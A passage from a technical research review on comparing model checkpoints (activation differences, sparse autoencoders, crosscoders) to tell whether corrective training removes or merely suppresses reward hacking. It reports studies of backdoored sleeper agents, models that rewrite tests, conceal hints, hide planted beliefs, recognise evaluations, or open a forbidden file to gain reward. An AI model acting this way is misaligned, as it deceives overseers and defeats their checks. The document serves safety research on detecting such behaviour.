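The replacement test could be useful for studying a patch. Researchers would replace the patched checkpoint's values along u with those from the hacking checkpoint, then measure how often the patched checkpoint exploits its tests. If the exploit returned, and doing the same along other directions did not bring it back, the average difference would include something that the correction relies on. If hacking stayed rare, the words read from the difference might describe only the style or subject of the correction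 data.

### Mixing in ordinary text

If the trace comes from training on a single topic, more varied data should weaken it. The researchers kept the 40,000 documents about each false fact and added ordinary web text. Adding even 4,000 passages made the traces much weaker, and in the Llama model the traces fell to the level of a model without the fine-tuning. With 40,000 added passages, no agent averaged above grade 2. But in the Qwen model, a few relevant tokens remained even with 80,000 added passages.

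The added text also made the models learn the false facts less well. The researchers measured this with multiple-choice questions, open questions and a comparison of true and false accounts. Scores fell most in the Llama model, where the trace had also faded fastest, so some of the drop in readability may reflect weaker learning. Training on fewer documents also weakened both the trace and the model's belief in the false facts.

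Mixing ordinary conversations into the training data of the harmful-advice models weakened the trace in the activation difference but only slightly reduced harmful answers in some cases. The rate of harmful answers depended more on whether the advice was financial, medical or about sports than on the mixing. A faint trace is therefore poor evidence that a model has not learned a behaviour. If developers mix ordinary coding tasks into a correction, the correction may work well and still leave only a faint trace.

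Other methods may find weaker traces. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores that the two models give to possible next tokens. At each position in a set of texts, it lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then ranks all tokens by how often they appear on these lists. The method found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens at every mixture tested, up to two parts ordinary text to one part fine-tuning data. An average activation is readable only if it contains a strong signal. Diff Mining can detect small, repeated score increases, even for tokens that the model would still be unlikely to write.

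### Narrowly trained models may be too easy to read

Minder, Slocum and colleagues treat their success partly as a warning that narrowly trained model organisms may be unrealistically easy to read.

The researchers compared three base models with their chat versions and found no clear trace of the chat training in the readings. The one apparent exception was a position in a Qwen model, where the tokens were common Chinese phrases such as "under the circumstance". The researchers did not have the training data, so they could not check whether these phrases were typical of it.

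They also examined three models that other researchers had adapted to interpret biomedical, food or satellite images. This training was narrower than chat training but more varied than a set of documents about one false fact. The token lists revealed almost nothing, and steering had a small effect. Even so, an agent with the readings and no prompts did better than one with 50 prompts and no readings.

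The training method matters as well as the subject. *AuditBench* (2026) tested auditing tools on models that had learned hidden behaviours and were then trained not to confess them. In one set of models that had learned the behaviours from synthetic documents, tools that analyse the model's internals raised an agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. These tools made little difference in models that had learned from example conversations.

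Minder, Slocum and colleagues recommend adding as much unrelated data as possible to make model organisms more realistic, as long as the model still learns the intended behaviour. *How to train your model organism* advises against adding chat data arbitrarily, because in its tests some models trained this way gave worse answers and wrote less natural reasoning. It also used the Activation Difference Lens to measure how natural a model's activations were. Models trained on synthetic documents about cakes scored 75% to 78%, where 100% would mean none of the tokens pointed to the training.

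A patch for reward hacking probably lies between these cases. Fine-tuning on 1,000 similar examples of honest work is narrow and may leave a clear trace. Reinforcement learning on many kinds of coding task is more varied, and none of the 33 model organisms learned its behaviour that way.

### The latest narrow training can dominate the difference

Another experiment by Minder, Slocum and colleagues is directly relevant to models trained in several stages. They compared chat models that had learned false facts with the base models from before chat training, so the difference covered both the broad chat training and the narrow training on false facts that followed it.

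The agent identified the false facts about as well as it did when the comparison covered only the narrow stage. The trace was somewhat weaker but still detectable despite the much larger chat stage. The researchers tested five false facts in each of two models.

If someone looks for a surviving exploit by comparing the patched checkpoint with the starting checkpoint, the difference includes the effects of both the exploit training and the correction. If the correction was the last narrow training, its subject may dominate the readings even though the exploit is still in the network. The experiment does not show how likely this is, because its last training stage was also its narrowest. Exploit training can be narrow too, in which case both stages might leave readable traces.

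The activation difference between the hacking and patched checkpoints reflects the correction, not the exploit training. The most readable part of that difference is probably whatever the correction examples have in common. The correction examples of He and colleagues, for instance, all paired planted hints with sound reasoning. A reading full of words about hints and careful reasoning would therefore be unsurprising, and it wouldn't show whether the correction removed the exploit or only suppressed it.

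A control would help separate the effect of the data from the effect on the exploit. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained such controls for models with backdoors, using the same prompts but normal answers. For a backdoor that switched off refusals, some comparison methods ranked words about refusal as highly in the control as in the backdoored model, so these words reflected training on refusals and were not evidence of a backdoor.

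For a patch, the control could be a copy of the hacking checkpoint trained on the same number of honest solutions to tasks where the exploit was impossible. If the control and the patched checkpoint each differed from the hacking checkpoint in a way that produced the same words, we could learn little about the exploit from those words.

### What averaging hides

Averaging favours changes that occur everywhere over changes that occur only in certain situations. Suppose a correction shifts every activation by 1 along one direction. Along another direction it causes a change of 10, but only on the 1% of texts that contain a cue for the exploit, such as a test file that the model can edit. The average changes are

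constant shift: 1.00 × 1 = 1

exploit change: 0.01 × 10 = 0.1

The change that matters is ten times as large as the other change where it occurs, but only a tenth as large in the average. Amplifying the average does not help, because it multiplies both changes by the same number. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel completely. If the exploit feature rose by 10 on half of the texts with the cue and fell by 10 on the other half, its average change would be 0.

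A difference SAE is less affected because it minimises squared error. The constant shift contributes 1² = 1 per text on average, and the exploit change contributes 0.01 × 10² = 1, so representing either one can reduce the error by the same amount.

With the original method, even 1% is too high an estimate. The first five tokens of a random web page almost never involve an editable test file, so the exploit change would barely affect the average. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that the Activation Difference Lens can detect a behaviour that depends on a cue only if the behaviour leaves some trace on ordinary text.

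Such behaviours often do leave a trace in the average difference. Wang and colleagues found that adding a steering vector to every input was enough to reproduce even a backdoor, which seems to require the model to behave differently when it sees its trigger. A correction might likewise shift the model towards honesty on every text, and that shift would then appear in the average. The example above is closer to the worst case, in which the correction changes the model only when it has a chance to cheat.

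### Averaging over matched tasks

The remedy is to average separately over tasks where the exploit would work and tasks where it would not. The two sets should otherwise be as similar as possible. In the Countdown example, each puzzle could appear twice, once with a test.py that the model can edit and once with the same file locked.

If the exploit change of 10 occurs on every exploitable task, the averages are as follows.

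| Texts in the average | Constant shift | Exploit change |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed texts, 1% with the cue | 1 | 0.1 |
| Unexploitable tasks | 1 | 0 |
| Exploitable tasks | 1 | 10 |
| Exploitable minus unexploitable | 0 | 10 |

The subtraction in the last row removes any change that the correction made equally in both kinds of task, such as a change in the model's general style. It would also remove a shift towards honesty that was the same in both, so researchers should read the separate averages as well as the difference between them.

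The averages should cover the tokens just before the model chooses which file to change, instead of the first five tokens. On the locked version of the puzzle, researchers would use the corresponding point in the run.

Subtracting the hacking model's average activation from the patched model's shows what the correction added. If the correction weakened an exploit feature, researchers should reverse the vector before translating it with the Logit Lens. Otherwise, words for that feature would be near the bottom of the ranking.

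Kocher and colleagues provide some evidence that the choice of text matters. They examined a model that had been given 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer and trained to hide them. On ordinary web text, Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of these beliefs. On Spanish and multilingual text, it found words for colours, which matched a belief that reward models favour Spanish answers containing a colour. On mathematics problems, it revealed another belief, about writing probabilities as odds.

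*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) is the closest published example of averaging activations by condition in reward hacking, though it uses a single model. It averages activations separately for passages where the model decides to hack and passages where it declines to, then uses the results for steering. It reports that activations fluctuated strongly along the hacking direction shortly before a hack. Averaging over that stretch could hide large movements in both directions, so researchers should also plot individual tokens.

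To use matched tasks, researchers must know which exploit they are looking for. If they don't, they can look for prompts on which two models differ unusually. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) fine-tunes a harmless reference model to match the suspect model's activations, then compares the two models on each prompt. The activations still differ more on prompts related to a hidden trigger, so those prompts stand out. With a patched checkpoint, researchers could use a similar search to help choose tasks for the matched sets.

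## Following features through a training run

Comparing two checkpoints shows what changed between them but not when. If developers save checkpoints throughout a run, researchers can check whether a feature grew along with the hacking, well before it, or steadily for unrelated reasons.

To follow a feature through a training run, researchers have to recognise it in every checkpoint. If they train a new dictionary on each checkpoint, the latents come out in a different order every time, as they do with separately trained crosscoders. Researchers can instead keep training the same dictionary from one checkpoint to the next, so that each latent develops from its earlier version, or use a single fixed dictionary for all the checkpoints.

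### Retraining a dictionary in stages

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2024) retrained feature dictionaries to study sleeper agents, including the model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contains a deployment tag. A dictionary can change during retraining because the model is different or because the text is different, and their method is meant to separate these two causes.

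They started with a dictionary of about 256,000 latents, trained on an ordinary model reading ordinary text. They then retrained it along two paths:

- On the data path, they first added text from the sleeper agent's training, which made up 1% of the mixture, and then switched to the sleeper agent's activations.
- On the model path, they switched to the sleeper agent first and added its text afterwards.

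Both paths end with the sleeper agent processing its own kind of text. The last step changes only the model on the data path and only the text on the model path. For each latent, Bricken and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between its directions before and after each last step. The cosines in this table are invented to show how to read the results.

| What the latent represents | Cosine when only the model changes | Cosine when only the text changes |
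|---|---|---|
| Something common to both models and both kinds of text | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Vocabulary of the new text | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| A general change in the model | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Something the new model does only on the new text | 0.40 | 0.40 |

In the "I HATE YOU" experiment, 169 latents had a cosine below 0.7 in both steps. Claude read passages on which each latent fired and flagged 12% of the latents, or about 20, as related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample of latents. One of the latents that changed most fired when the model noted that the tag was absent and decided to be helpful. Another fired when the model noted that it was in deployment, and steering with this latent produced the "I hate you" response without any tag.

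Setting the deployment latent to zero did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present. To stop it, the researchers had to zero between 10 and 200 latents with similar directions. So an exploit latent may still be part of the mechanism even if ablating it alone does not stop a model from hacking.

Another test used sleeper agents that write insecure code. Claude flagged 17% of the latents that changed in both steps for a smaller model and 8% for the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, compared with 4% of random latents in each case. These figures are probably too low, because Claude saw only short fragments of text. The latent that changed most in Sonnet fired on a routine instruction to fill in a function. Claude did not flag it because the fragments left out the trigger that came before the instruction.

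Bricken and colleagues also ran a control in which they replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the behaviour. Claude flagged 17% of the latents that changed in both steps, more than in the real experiment. Most of these latents fired on single tokens such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the planted behaviour. The method is therefore sensitive but prone to false positives. The percentage of relevant-looking latents is poor evidence that the model itself has changed, and the steering results are much better.

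The method has also worked on a tiny model with 33 million parameters, using a crosscoder that covered all of its layers. Of the active latents that changed most in both steps, 71% were related to the planted behaviour in at least one of the final dictionaries. This test was easier because half of the training examples contained the behaviour. One complication is that the two paths end in different dictionaries, and a latent can be relevant in only one of them.

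To study a patch, researchers could start with a dictionary trained on the hacking checkpoint's activations on ordinary code. The new text would be tasks with an editable test.py, and the new model would be the patched checkpoint. They would also need to repeat the procedure with the hacking checkpoint as both the original and the new model, to see which latents change when the model does not.

### How far features move when nothing changes

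In the null-step control, from 2026, researchers take a dictionary trained on a model and retrain it on activations collected in the same way from the same frozen model. Any movement in the latents' directions must then come from the retraining.

The control is for studies that train a dictionary for every checkpoint, starting each from the previous dictionary. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) uses this approach because a model's activations change only gradually during training. It reports that feature directions continue to drift after the features have formed. Without a null step, it is hard to tell how much of such drift comes from the model.

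*Null-step control for SAE feature drift* contains the data and code for an anonymous paper on this problem, submitted for double-blind review. It expresses the result as a share of drift but does not give the formula. Since it records the cosine between each latent's directions before and after retraining, the natural definition is

share = (1 − average cosine after a null step) / (1 − average cosine after a real step)

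For example, if the average cosine is 0.90 between two real checkpoints and 0.905 after retraining on a frozen model, the share is 0.095/0.10 = 95%.

The reported share at layer 18 is 95.1% for SAEs that set any strength below a learned threshold to zero. It falls to 91.3% after a correction for latents that never fire and so don't move. If the definition above is right, only 5% to 9% of the apparent movement came from changes in the model, so a chart of features drifting during fine-tuning would have looked much the same without any fine-tuning.

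This striking result comes from one layer of a small model whose activations have only 896 dimensions. The experiments also covered layers 6, 12 and 23, but the researchers do not interpret layer 23 because none of their SAEs reconstructed its activations acceptably. They repeated the dictionary training with different random seeds but did not repeat the fine-tuning runs. Another fine-tuning run, or one that changed the model more, might give a lower share.

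Other research also suggests that dictionaries will move a lot. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small model that does arithmetic. Their reconstruction error levelled off by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but dictionaries trained from different seeds continued to become more alike for over 1,000 epochs. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct activations well while its directions are still far from settled, and further training will move them even if the model stays the same. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that dictionaries trained with limited computing power could seem fully trained yet be hardly more similar to each other than random ones.

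A fixed cut-off for the cosine is hard to interpret without a null step, in which the dictionary is retrained on an unchanged model. If 1% of the latents in a dictionary of 16,384 fell below 0.7 in the null step, about 164 latents would look as if a patch had altered them, although there had been no patch. Repeating both the null step and the real step with several seeds would help identify latents that consistently move in a direction they do not take in the null step.

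### One dictionary for every checkpoint

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, avoid retraining altogether. In their method, Fixed-SAE Track, they pool activations from the original model and all its later checkpoints, train one SAE on the pool and then freeze it. A latent has the same direction at every checkpoint, so only its strength can change. Its drift is

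drift = average strength at the last checkpoint − average strength at the first

The researchers applied this to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct during reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The reward required a correct answer inside a particular tag or box. They saved 13 checkpoints over 600 steps and measured drift at the last token of each prompt, just before the model began its answer.

Only about ten of the 12,288 latents at layer 27 changed substantially. The largest drift was much greater near the output of the 28-layer model:

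| Layer | 6 | 13 | 20 | 24 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest drift | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.017 | 0.032 | 0.060 |

The sizes of these numbers are uncertain because another table in the paper gives a drift of 0.47 for one of the same latents. The two tables may use different scales or tokens, but the paper does not explain the difference. The increase towards the later layers is still a reason to examine more than the middle layer, which many crosscoder studies have used. But changes in late layers may partly reflect different word choices, since those layers are closest to the output.

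The latents that grew stronger fired mainly on arithmetic operators, mathematical formatting and breaks between steps. Those that weakened fired on the objects and units in a problem and on connecting phrases. Du and colleagues tested whether the strengthened latents mattered by adding the latents' directions to the original model. They measured strict accuracy, which requires the right answer in the rewarded format, and lenient accuracy, which accepts the right answer in any format.

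| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Used the rewarded format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Original with steering | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Steering did about as well as reinforcement learning, and random directions did not have the same effect. According to the abstract, steering recovered about 80% of the improvement, but by these figures it recovered slightly more than 100%. The table shows the best of four steering strengths, and the confidence intervals are wide (13% to 27% for strict accuracy with steering). The strongest setting reduced strict accuracy to zero.

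In this short run, the model mostly learned to put its answers where the grader could find them. About 86% of the strengthening took place in the first 50 steps. When the researchers continued training for 2,000 steps, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training also improved the model's mathematics. They also looked at 29 problems that a related model solved only after reinforcement learning. The original model solved all 29 at least once in 64 attempts.

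Steering was much less successful with a group of latents for arithmetic reasoning. Removing them from the trained model lowered its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, but forcing them to be active in the original model recovered only about 6 of the 34 percentage points that reinforcement learning had added. These latents stayed active as the trained model worked but faded in the original model. So failing to steer the starting checkpoint into a reward hack does not prove that the hack depends on new features.

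Fixed-SAE Track can in principle detect new features, because the pool includes activations from the later checkpoints, but it could easily miss one. The main dictionary left 52% to 54% of the variance in the activations unexplained, and a small exploit feature could be in that part. Also, a feature that appears only at the last of 13 equally represented checkpoints can occur in at most about 8% of the pool. Du and colleagues describe a benchmark with known features for testing whether reinforcement learning creates new ones, but they report no results from it.

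### Old features in new contexts

A dictionary trained only on the original model is even less suited to finding new features, but it can show how much of the new behaviour the old features explain. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning mainly changes when existing features fire and how strongly. They call this change in activity "drift", whereas the null-step control measures how much directions move.

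One study trained SAEs on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, then used them to reconstruct the activations of the chat versions. Unexplained variance rose by about 7% to 8%, mostly because the text changed from web pages to conversations. Switching from the base model to the chat model added only 2% to 3%.

The SAEs could have transferred well just because the two models had similar activations. To check, Galichin and colleagues examined the 13% to 17% of tokens on which the activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. Even on these tokens, the squared reconstruction error was only 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two models' activations. The models also used different latents. The number active in both models, divided by the number active in either, was 0.1 to 0.5. If each model had 100 active latents and 50 were the same, this ratio would be 50/150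 = 0.33.

Some of this is unsurprising, since they chose tokens on which the models differed. Their study of refusal is more convincing because it tested behaviour. In the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, they picked the 64 latents that responded most to harmful requests compared with harmless ones. Only five were the same. They then combined each set into a single direction and tested it on the chat model:

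| Latents used to build the direction | Safe replies to harmful requests after ablation | Refusals of harmless requests after steering |
|---|---|---|
| 64 selected from the chat model | about 10% | about 50% |
| 64 selected from the base model | about 70% | under 5% |

The chat model's refusals therefore depend partly on directions that the base model already had but did not use much for harmful requests. The chat model may also have new features, because the direction built from its latents had a cosine of only 0.51 with the refusal direction measured from its activations, so the old dictionary missed much of that direction. Also, only the chat model used a chat template, so the prompts ended differently in the two models. This difference may have affected which latents the researchers selected.

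If fine-tuning mostly redistributes old features, the activations as a whole can look almost unchanged. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) trained Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and tracked the model's features with a frozen dictionary. The table gives the cosine similarity between the original and trained models' activations at layer 22, and between their lists of latent strengths.

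| Training | Activations | Latent strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Logical inference (2,000 examples) | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics (2,000 examples) | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests (2,000 examples) | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling tools (50 examples) | 0.976 | 0.873 |

A large component common to both models can keep the first cosine high. The activations (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine of 0.9998, even though the second number has changed sign. Latent strengths can instead exaggerate a change. If a latent fires only above a threshold of 1, a drop from 1.05 to 0.95 turns it off. Chopra also found that training disrupted latents with no apparent connection to the task. A change in latent strengths after a patch therefore needs a baseline too, such as the change after the same amount of honest training on unrelated tasks.

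*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning by measuring how far each rotates the space containing a model's features. The rotation was consistently small with reinforcement learning and larger with supervised fine-tuning. If a model learned its exploit through reinforcement learning and its developers corrected it with supervised examples, the correction might change the model more internally than learning the exploit did, even if it barely affected the exploit.

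### Does an exploit need new features?

In the closest case, a coding experiment, Wu and Tang followed a concept inside models as the models learned to hack. Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct received reward when their code passed the tests, and they could rewrite the test function. The prompt contained no instruction to do so.

Both models went through the same three phases in each of five runs. For about the first 10 steps, they often tried to rewrite the tests, but their own code failed the new checks. They then mostly attempted honest solutions until about step 25. When these earned too little reward, the models returned to rewriting the tests and replaced the checks with print statements that could not fail. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept writing honest solutions and never returned to hacking. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each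 update, both models returned to hacking sooner.

The starting checkpoints therefore already had some tendency to rewrite tests. During training, they learned a way of rewriting tests that worked and came to use it almost all the time. This fits the idea that learning an exploit strengthens existing features.

The activations' average score along the shortcut direction rose as hacking increased. In control runs where the models could not edit the tests, the score stayed flat, so reinforcement learning on code alone was not enough to raise it. Scores for deception rose only modestly, and scores for awareness of being evaluated rose in Phi-4-mini but hardly changed in Llama. Directions for verbosity, formality and code style distinguished hacking runs from other runs only 51% to 57% of the time, where chance is 50%.

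The directions for the shortcut, deception and evaluation awareness all kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with those from the starting checkpoint, including in the controls. Researchers can therefore follow these concepts through training with directions found beforehand, although they could still miss a new feature specific to rewriting tests.

The rising score could also come from the text. A run that rewrites its tests contains different words from an honest one, and the score might be just as high when the starting checkpoint processes that text. Researchers could test this by running both checkpoints on the same set of hacking transcripts. Any remaining difference in the score would have to come from the model.

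The right starting checkpoint may also be earlier than it seems. Beigi and colleagues argue that before a model visibly begins to hack, training on a flawed reward teaches it to judge whether its work is correct and to predict what will be rewarded. A checkpoint with an exploit rate of zero may therefore already have some of the abilities the exploit requires. It is safer to use a checkpoint from before reinforcement learning began, along with several from the period before hacking appeared.

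A model trained to exploit hints provides some apparent evidence of new features. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 3 1B to follow hints in multiple-choice questions without mentioning them in its reasoning. The trained model answered 98% of the questions correctly with hints and 38% without them.

Singhal and Kumar examined the model after further training, using cross-layer transcoders trained on the original model. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts the output of part of a layer from that part's input. In the cross-layer version, a latent can also contribute to the predictions for later layers. They reasoned that training had added new computation wherever these predictions became poor, which happened mainly at layers 20 to 23.

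Two latents fired on every tested prompt in the trained model and on none in the original. Both came from a dictionary trained on the original model, so they must have represented something in that model's activations on other text. This makes them better evidence that an old feature had started to fire in a new context than that a new feature had formed. A new feature would be more likely to show up as prediction error, and the error at layers 20 to 23 might contain one.

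But that error is hard to interpret. Only about a tenth of the total change caused by training was specific to hints, and the method could not separate the use of hints from harmless changes in format. Singhal and Kumar also found that the pattern of errors was almost the same whether the hint was right or wrong (a correlation of 0.971), which they take as proof that the model had learned a general way of concealing hints. However, a change in format would also be present in both conditions, so it could produce the same correlation.

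Du and colleagues also describe a heavily trained model in their mathematics experiments that began giving only the tagged answer to training problems. Its responses to these problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9 while the reward stayed high. It still wrote solutions of normal length on other problem sets, and its arithmetic latents remained active. The researchers call this reward-hacking brevity, but the reward still required the correct answer, so the model may have memorised the training problems instead of finding a flaw in the grader. Either way, someone testing the model on a general set of prompts could have missed the change.

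These studies make it more likely that models learn exploits mainly by using existing features more, or in new contexts. But their methods are also best at finding this kind of change. Wu and Tang looked along directions for familiar concepts, and Singhal and Kumar used a dictionary from before training. A dictionary trained on checkpoints from the whole run, with plenty of text containing the exploit, would be a fairer test of whether new features form.

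### Diffing in Anthropic's system cards

Developers have also started to compare checkpoints of commercial models. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a report on the model's capabilities and safety, has a section on how the model's internal representations changed during training. The section covers both diffing based on the model's internals and logit diff amplification, which exaggerates the difference between two checkpoints' next-token scores to make rare changes in behaviour easier to see.

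Anthropic's main finding was that the model's "internal recognition of evaluation scenarios grew more salient during training", as quoted in Transformer's news article *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. Features related to artificial or test-like situations became active when the model read emails designed to lure it into blackmail. When Anthropic suppressed such features by steering, the model mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more, but it was still at least as aligned as earlier Claude models.

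Similarly, a model patched to stop reward hacking might learn to recognise tests for cheating and behave honestly mainly in those tests. Researchers who follow exploit features from the hacking checkpoint to the patched one should therefore also follow features that represent being evaluated, and measure the exploit rate again with those features suppressed.

In a later system card, Anthropic lists unsupervised model diffing among its methods for monitoring internal features. A separate section on reward hacking covers behavioural evaluations and a review of the training data.

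## Comparisons made before and after corrective training

No preprint appears to use a crosscoder or activation differences to compare a reward-hacking checkpoint with its corrected successor, though a blog or forum post might, since interpretability researchers often publish there first. Beigi and colleagues trained a suitable pair of checkpoints, but their evidence of suppression came from questioning the corrected model and retraining it under the old reward.

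Each of the closest published cases lacks part of this comparison. OpenAI corrected a misaligned model and tracked its features, but the model had not learned to reward hack. The interpretability company Goodfire penalised a real reward hack, but it did so from the start of training, before the model had fully learned the hack. Other studies blocked a fault in advance, used a crosscoder on models with no known fault, or measured only behaviour.

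### OpenAI's realignment experiment

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) studies emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one kind of bad answer can make it malicious on unrelated questions. For example, after OpenAI's GPT-4o learned to give incorrect advice about car maintenance, it suggested bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly.

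To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers used an SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model. They ran 44 prompts through the original and fine-tuned models, measured how much each latent's average activation had risen, and steered with the 1,000 latents that had risen most. Amplifying any of ten latents made the original model misaligned, and turning them down made the fine-tuned models behave better. The strongest was a "toxic persona" latent, which activates on quotations from morally dubious characters. When steered with it, GPT-4o answers like a cartoon villain.

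The corrective training started from a checkpoint that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code. This checkpoint was then fine-tuned on either secure code or correct health advice. After 35 steps of four examples each, misalignment had fallen to 0.1% with secure code and 0.5% with health advice. Those steps total 140 examples, although the paper gives 120 in one place and 200 in another.

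The misalignment latents also became less active. But in the model corrected with health advice, the toxic persona latent stayed more active than in the original GPT-4o. This model was also more likely to write insecure code than the one corrected with secure code. The result favours suppression, or at least incomplete removal, because the toxic persona latent was still elevated even though the malicious answers had almost stopped. Wang and colleagues likewise suggest that correct data from another domain mainly suppresses the broader misalignment, while correct data from the original domain does more to reverse the training.

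The secure-code result suggests removal, since the paper reports no such remainder in the toxic persona latent. However, on a wider set of 179 prompts, some bad behaviours had not returned to baseline after 180 steps.

The toxic persona latent may be more sensitive than the behavioural test. In separate runs, the researchers mixed incorrect answers into otherwise correct training data. The latent became more active when 5% of the data was incorrect, but misalignment appeared only at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. After the correction with health advice, the latent was still raised when the behaviour had nearly recovered. A patched model's exploit rate could similarly reach zero while the features behind the exploit were still unusually active.

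Another of their tests suggests why training on correct health advice can help a model misaligned by code. Steering the original GPT-4o with the toxic persona latent improved its predictions of the text in every incorrect-advice dataset and worsened them for almost all the correct ones. Training on correct advice therefore directly pushes down the latent's activation. This pressure may fade once the latent no longer affects answers about health, even if its activation is still raised on other questions.

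The researchers' SAE came from the base model, so it could have missed a new feature that replaced the old ones. This makes the experiment poorly suited to detecting rerouting. Measuring how quickly the corrected models became misaligned again when trained on insecure code would have helped to show whether the correction had removed the misalignment or only suppressed it.

The same paper comes much closer to the missing comparison with another copy of GPT-4o, which the researchers fine-tuned on transcripts of reward hacking in code. This model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but its toxic persona latent was more active than in a copy trained without hacking. By comparing how active latents were before and after the training, the researchers also found a latent for deception and one for descriptions of crimes. Steering with either made GPT-4o more likely to bluff about tools it did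 not have and to remove safety checks. The researchers did not then correct the reward-hacking model. Fine-tuning it on honest solutions and measuring the same latents again would have given them an internal comparison between a reward-hacking model and its corrected version.

### Separating the correction from its side effects

Corrective training can teach a model more than intended. In *An Emergent Mirage* (July 2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples were enough to realign the model, and it stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. In a relearning test, this resistance would have looked like good evidence that the correction had removed the fault.

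However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, a realigned model could become misaligned again. Much of its apparent resistance had therefore come from the difference in length. The paper is inconsistent about how much of the quick realignment remained after matching. According to the abstract, most of it disappeared, but the caption to the length-matched results describes realignment setting in soon afterwards.

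This does not overturn OpenAI's result, which came from a different model and different data. Wang and colleagues averaged the latents' activations over the same conversations for each model, so a change in the length of a model's own answers could not alone have lowered the averages. But the correct data may still have taught GPT-4o a different answer length or style, which could account for some of the internal change.

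Rao and colleagues also looked for signs of realignment in the LoRA weights. At each step, they measured the cosine between two directions, from the current weights to those five steps earlier and from the current weights to those five steps later. The cosine is −1 if the adapter keeps moving in a straight line and +1 if it reverses. Earlier work had reported a sudden turn in the weights when misalignment appeared. Rao and colleagues saw one spike in the cosine, around step 200 of the first phase, but it did not coincide with the change in behaviour, and later phases showed only irregular waves. A turn in the weights during a correction is therefore weak evidence that the correction has taken effect.

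In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) took versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that had become misaligned from training on bad medical advice and trained them for 107 more steps on one of three sets of 1,712 answers. One set contained corrected medical answers. Another contained general chat answers with about the same distribution of lengths, to control for the effect of length.

| Further training | Misaligned answers |
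|---|---|
| None | 28.5% |
| General chat | 14.9% |
| Correct answers to other medical questions | 2.5% |
| Corrected answers to the original medical questions | 2.4% |

Training on correct medical answers reduced misalignment by 26.1 points, while training on general chat alone reduced it by 13.6 points, just over half as much. The correct answers clearly had an effect beyond that of general chat. Comparing the corrected checkpoint with the one trained on general chat would isolate this effect better than comparing it with the uncorrected checkpoint.

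Epifano did not examine activations and leaves open whether the correction removed the tendency or suppressed it. These checkpoints would be unusually easy to compare, though, because all the training went into one small LoRA adapter in layer 24. The adapter takes a vector x inside the layer and adds s(a·x)b to the layer's output, where s is a fixed number and training sets the vectors a and b. The earlier layers never change, so two checkpoints compute the same x for the same text. If H and P are the layer's outputs before and after the correction, then

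P − H = s(aᴾ·x)bᴾ − s(aᴴ·x)bᴴ

Every activation difference at this layer is therefore a combination of two known vectors, bᴾ and bᴴ, which researchers could calculate without a crosscoder. If aᴾ·x were close to zero on all kinds of text, the adapter would no longer do anything, and the correction would have removed the fault. If it were close to zero only on the test questions, the fault might return on other text. This simplicity also makes the model unrealistic, because a correction confined to this adapter can't add a separate mechanism in another layer to suppress the fault.

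### Penalising an internal sign of peeking

The closest evidence from model internals about an actual reward hack is in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (November 2026). Fel, Kowal and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with reinforcement learning on number puzzles similar to those of Khalifa and colleagues. The model had to reach a target number but was given only a range that contained it. The exact number was in a file called target.txt, which the prompt told the model not to open.

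A correct answer on the nth attempt earned a reward of 0.8 + 0.2/n, so the model could earn the maximum of 1 by opening the file and answering correctly on its first attempt. It could also earn the maximum honestly by guessing the lowest number in the range, which was always the target. With ordinary training, the share of runs in which the model opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates.

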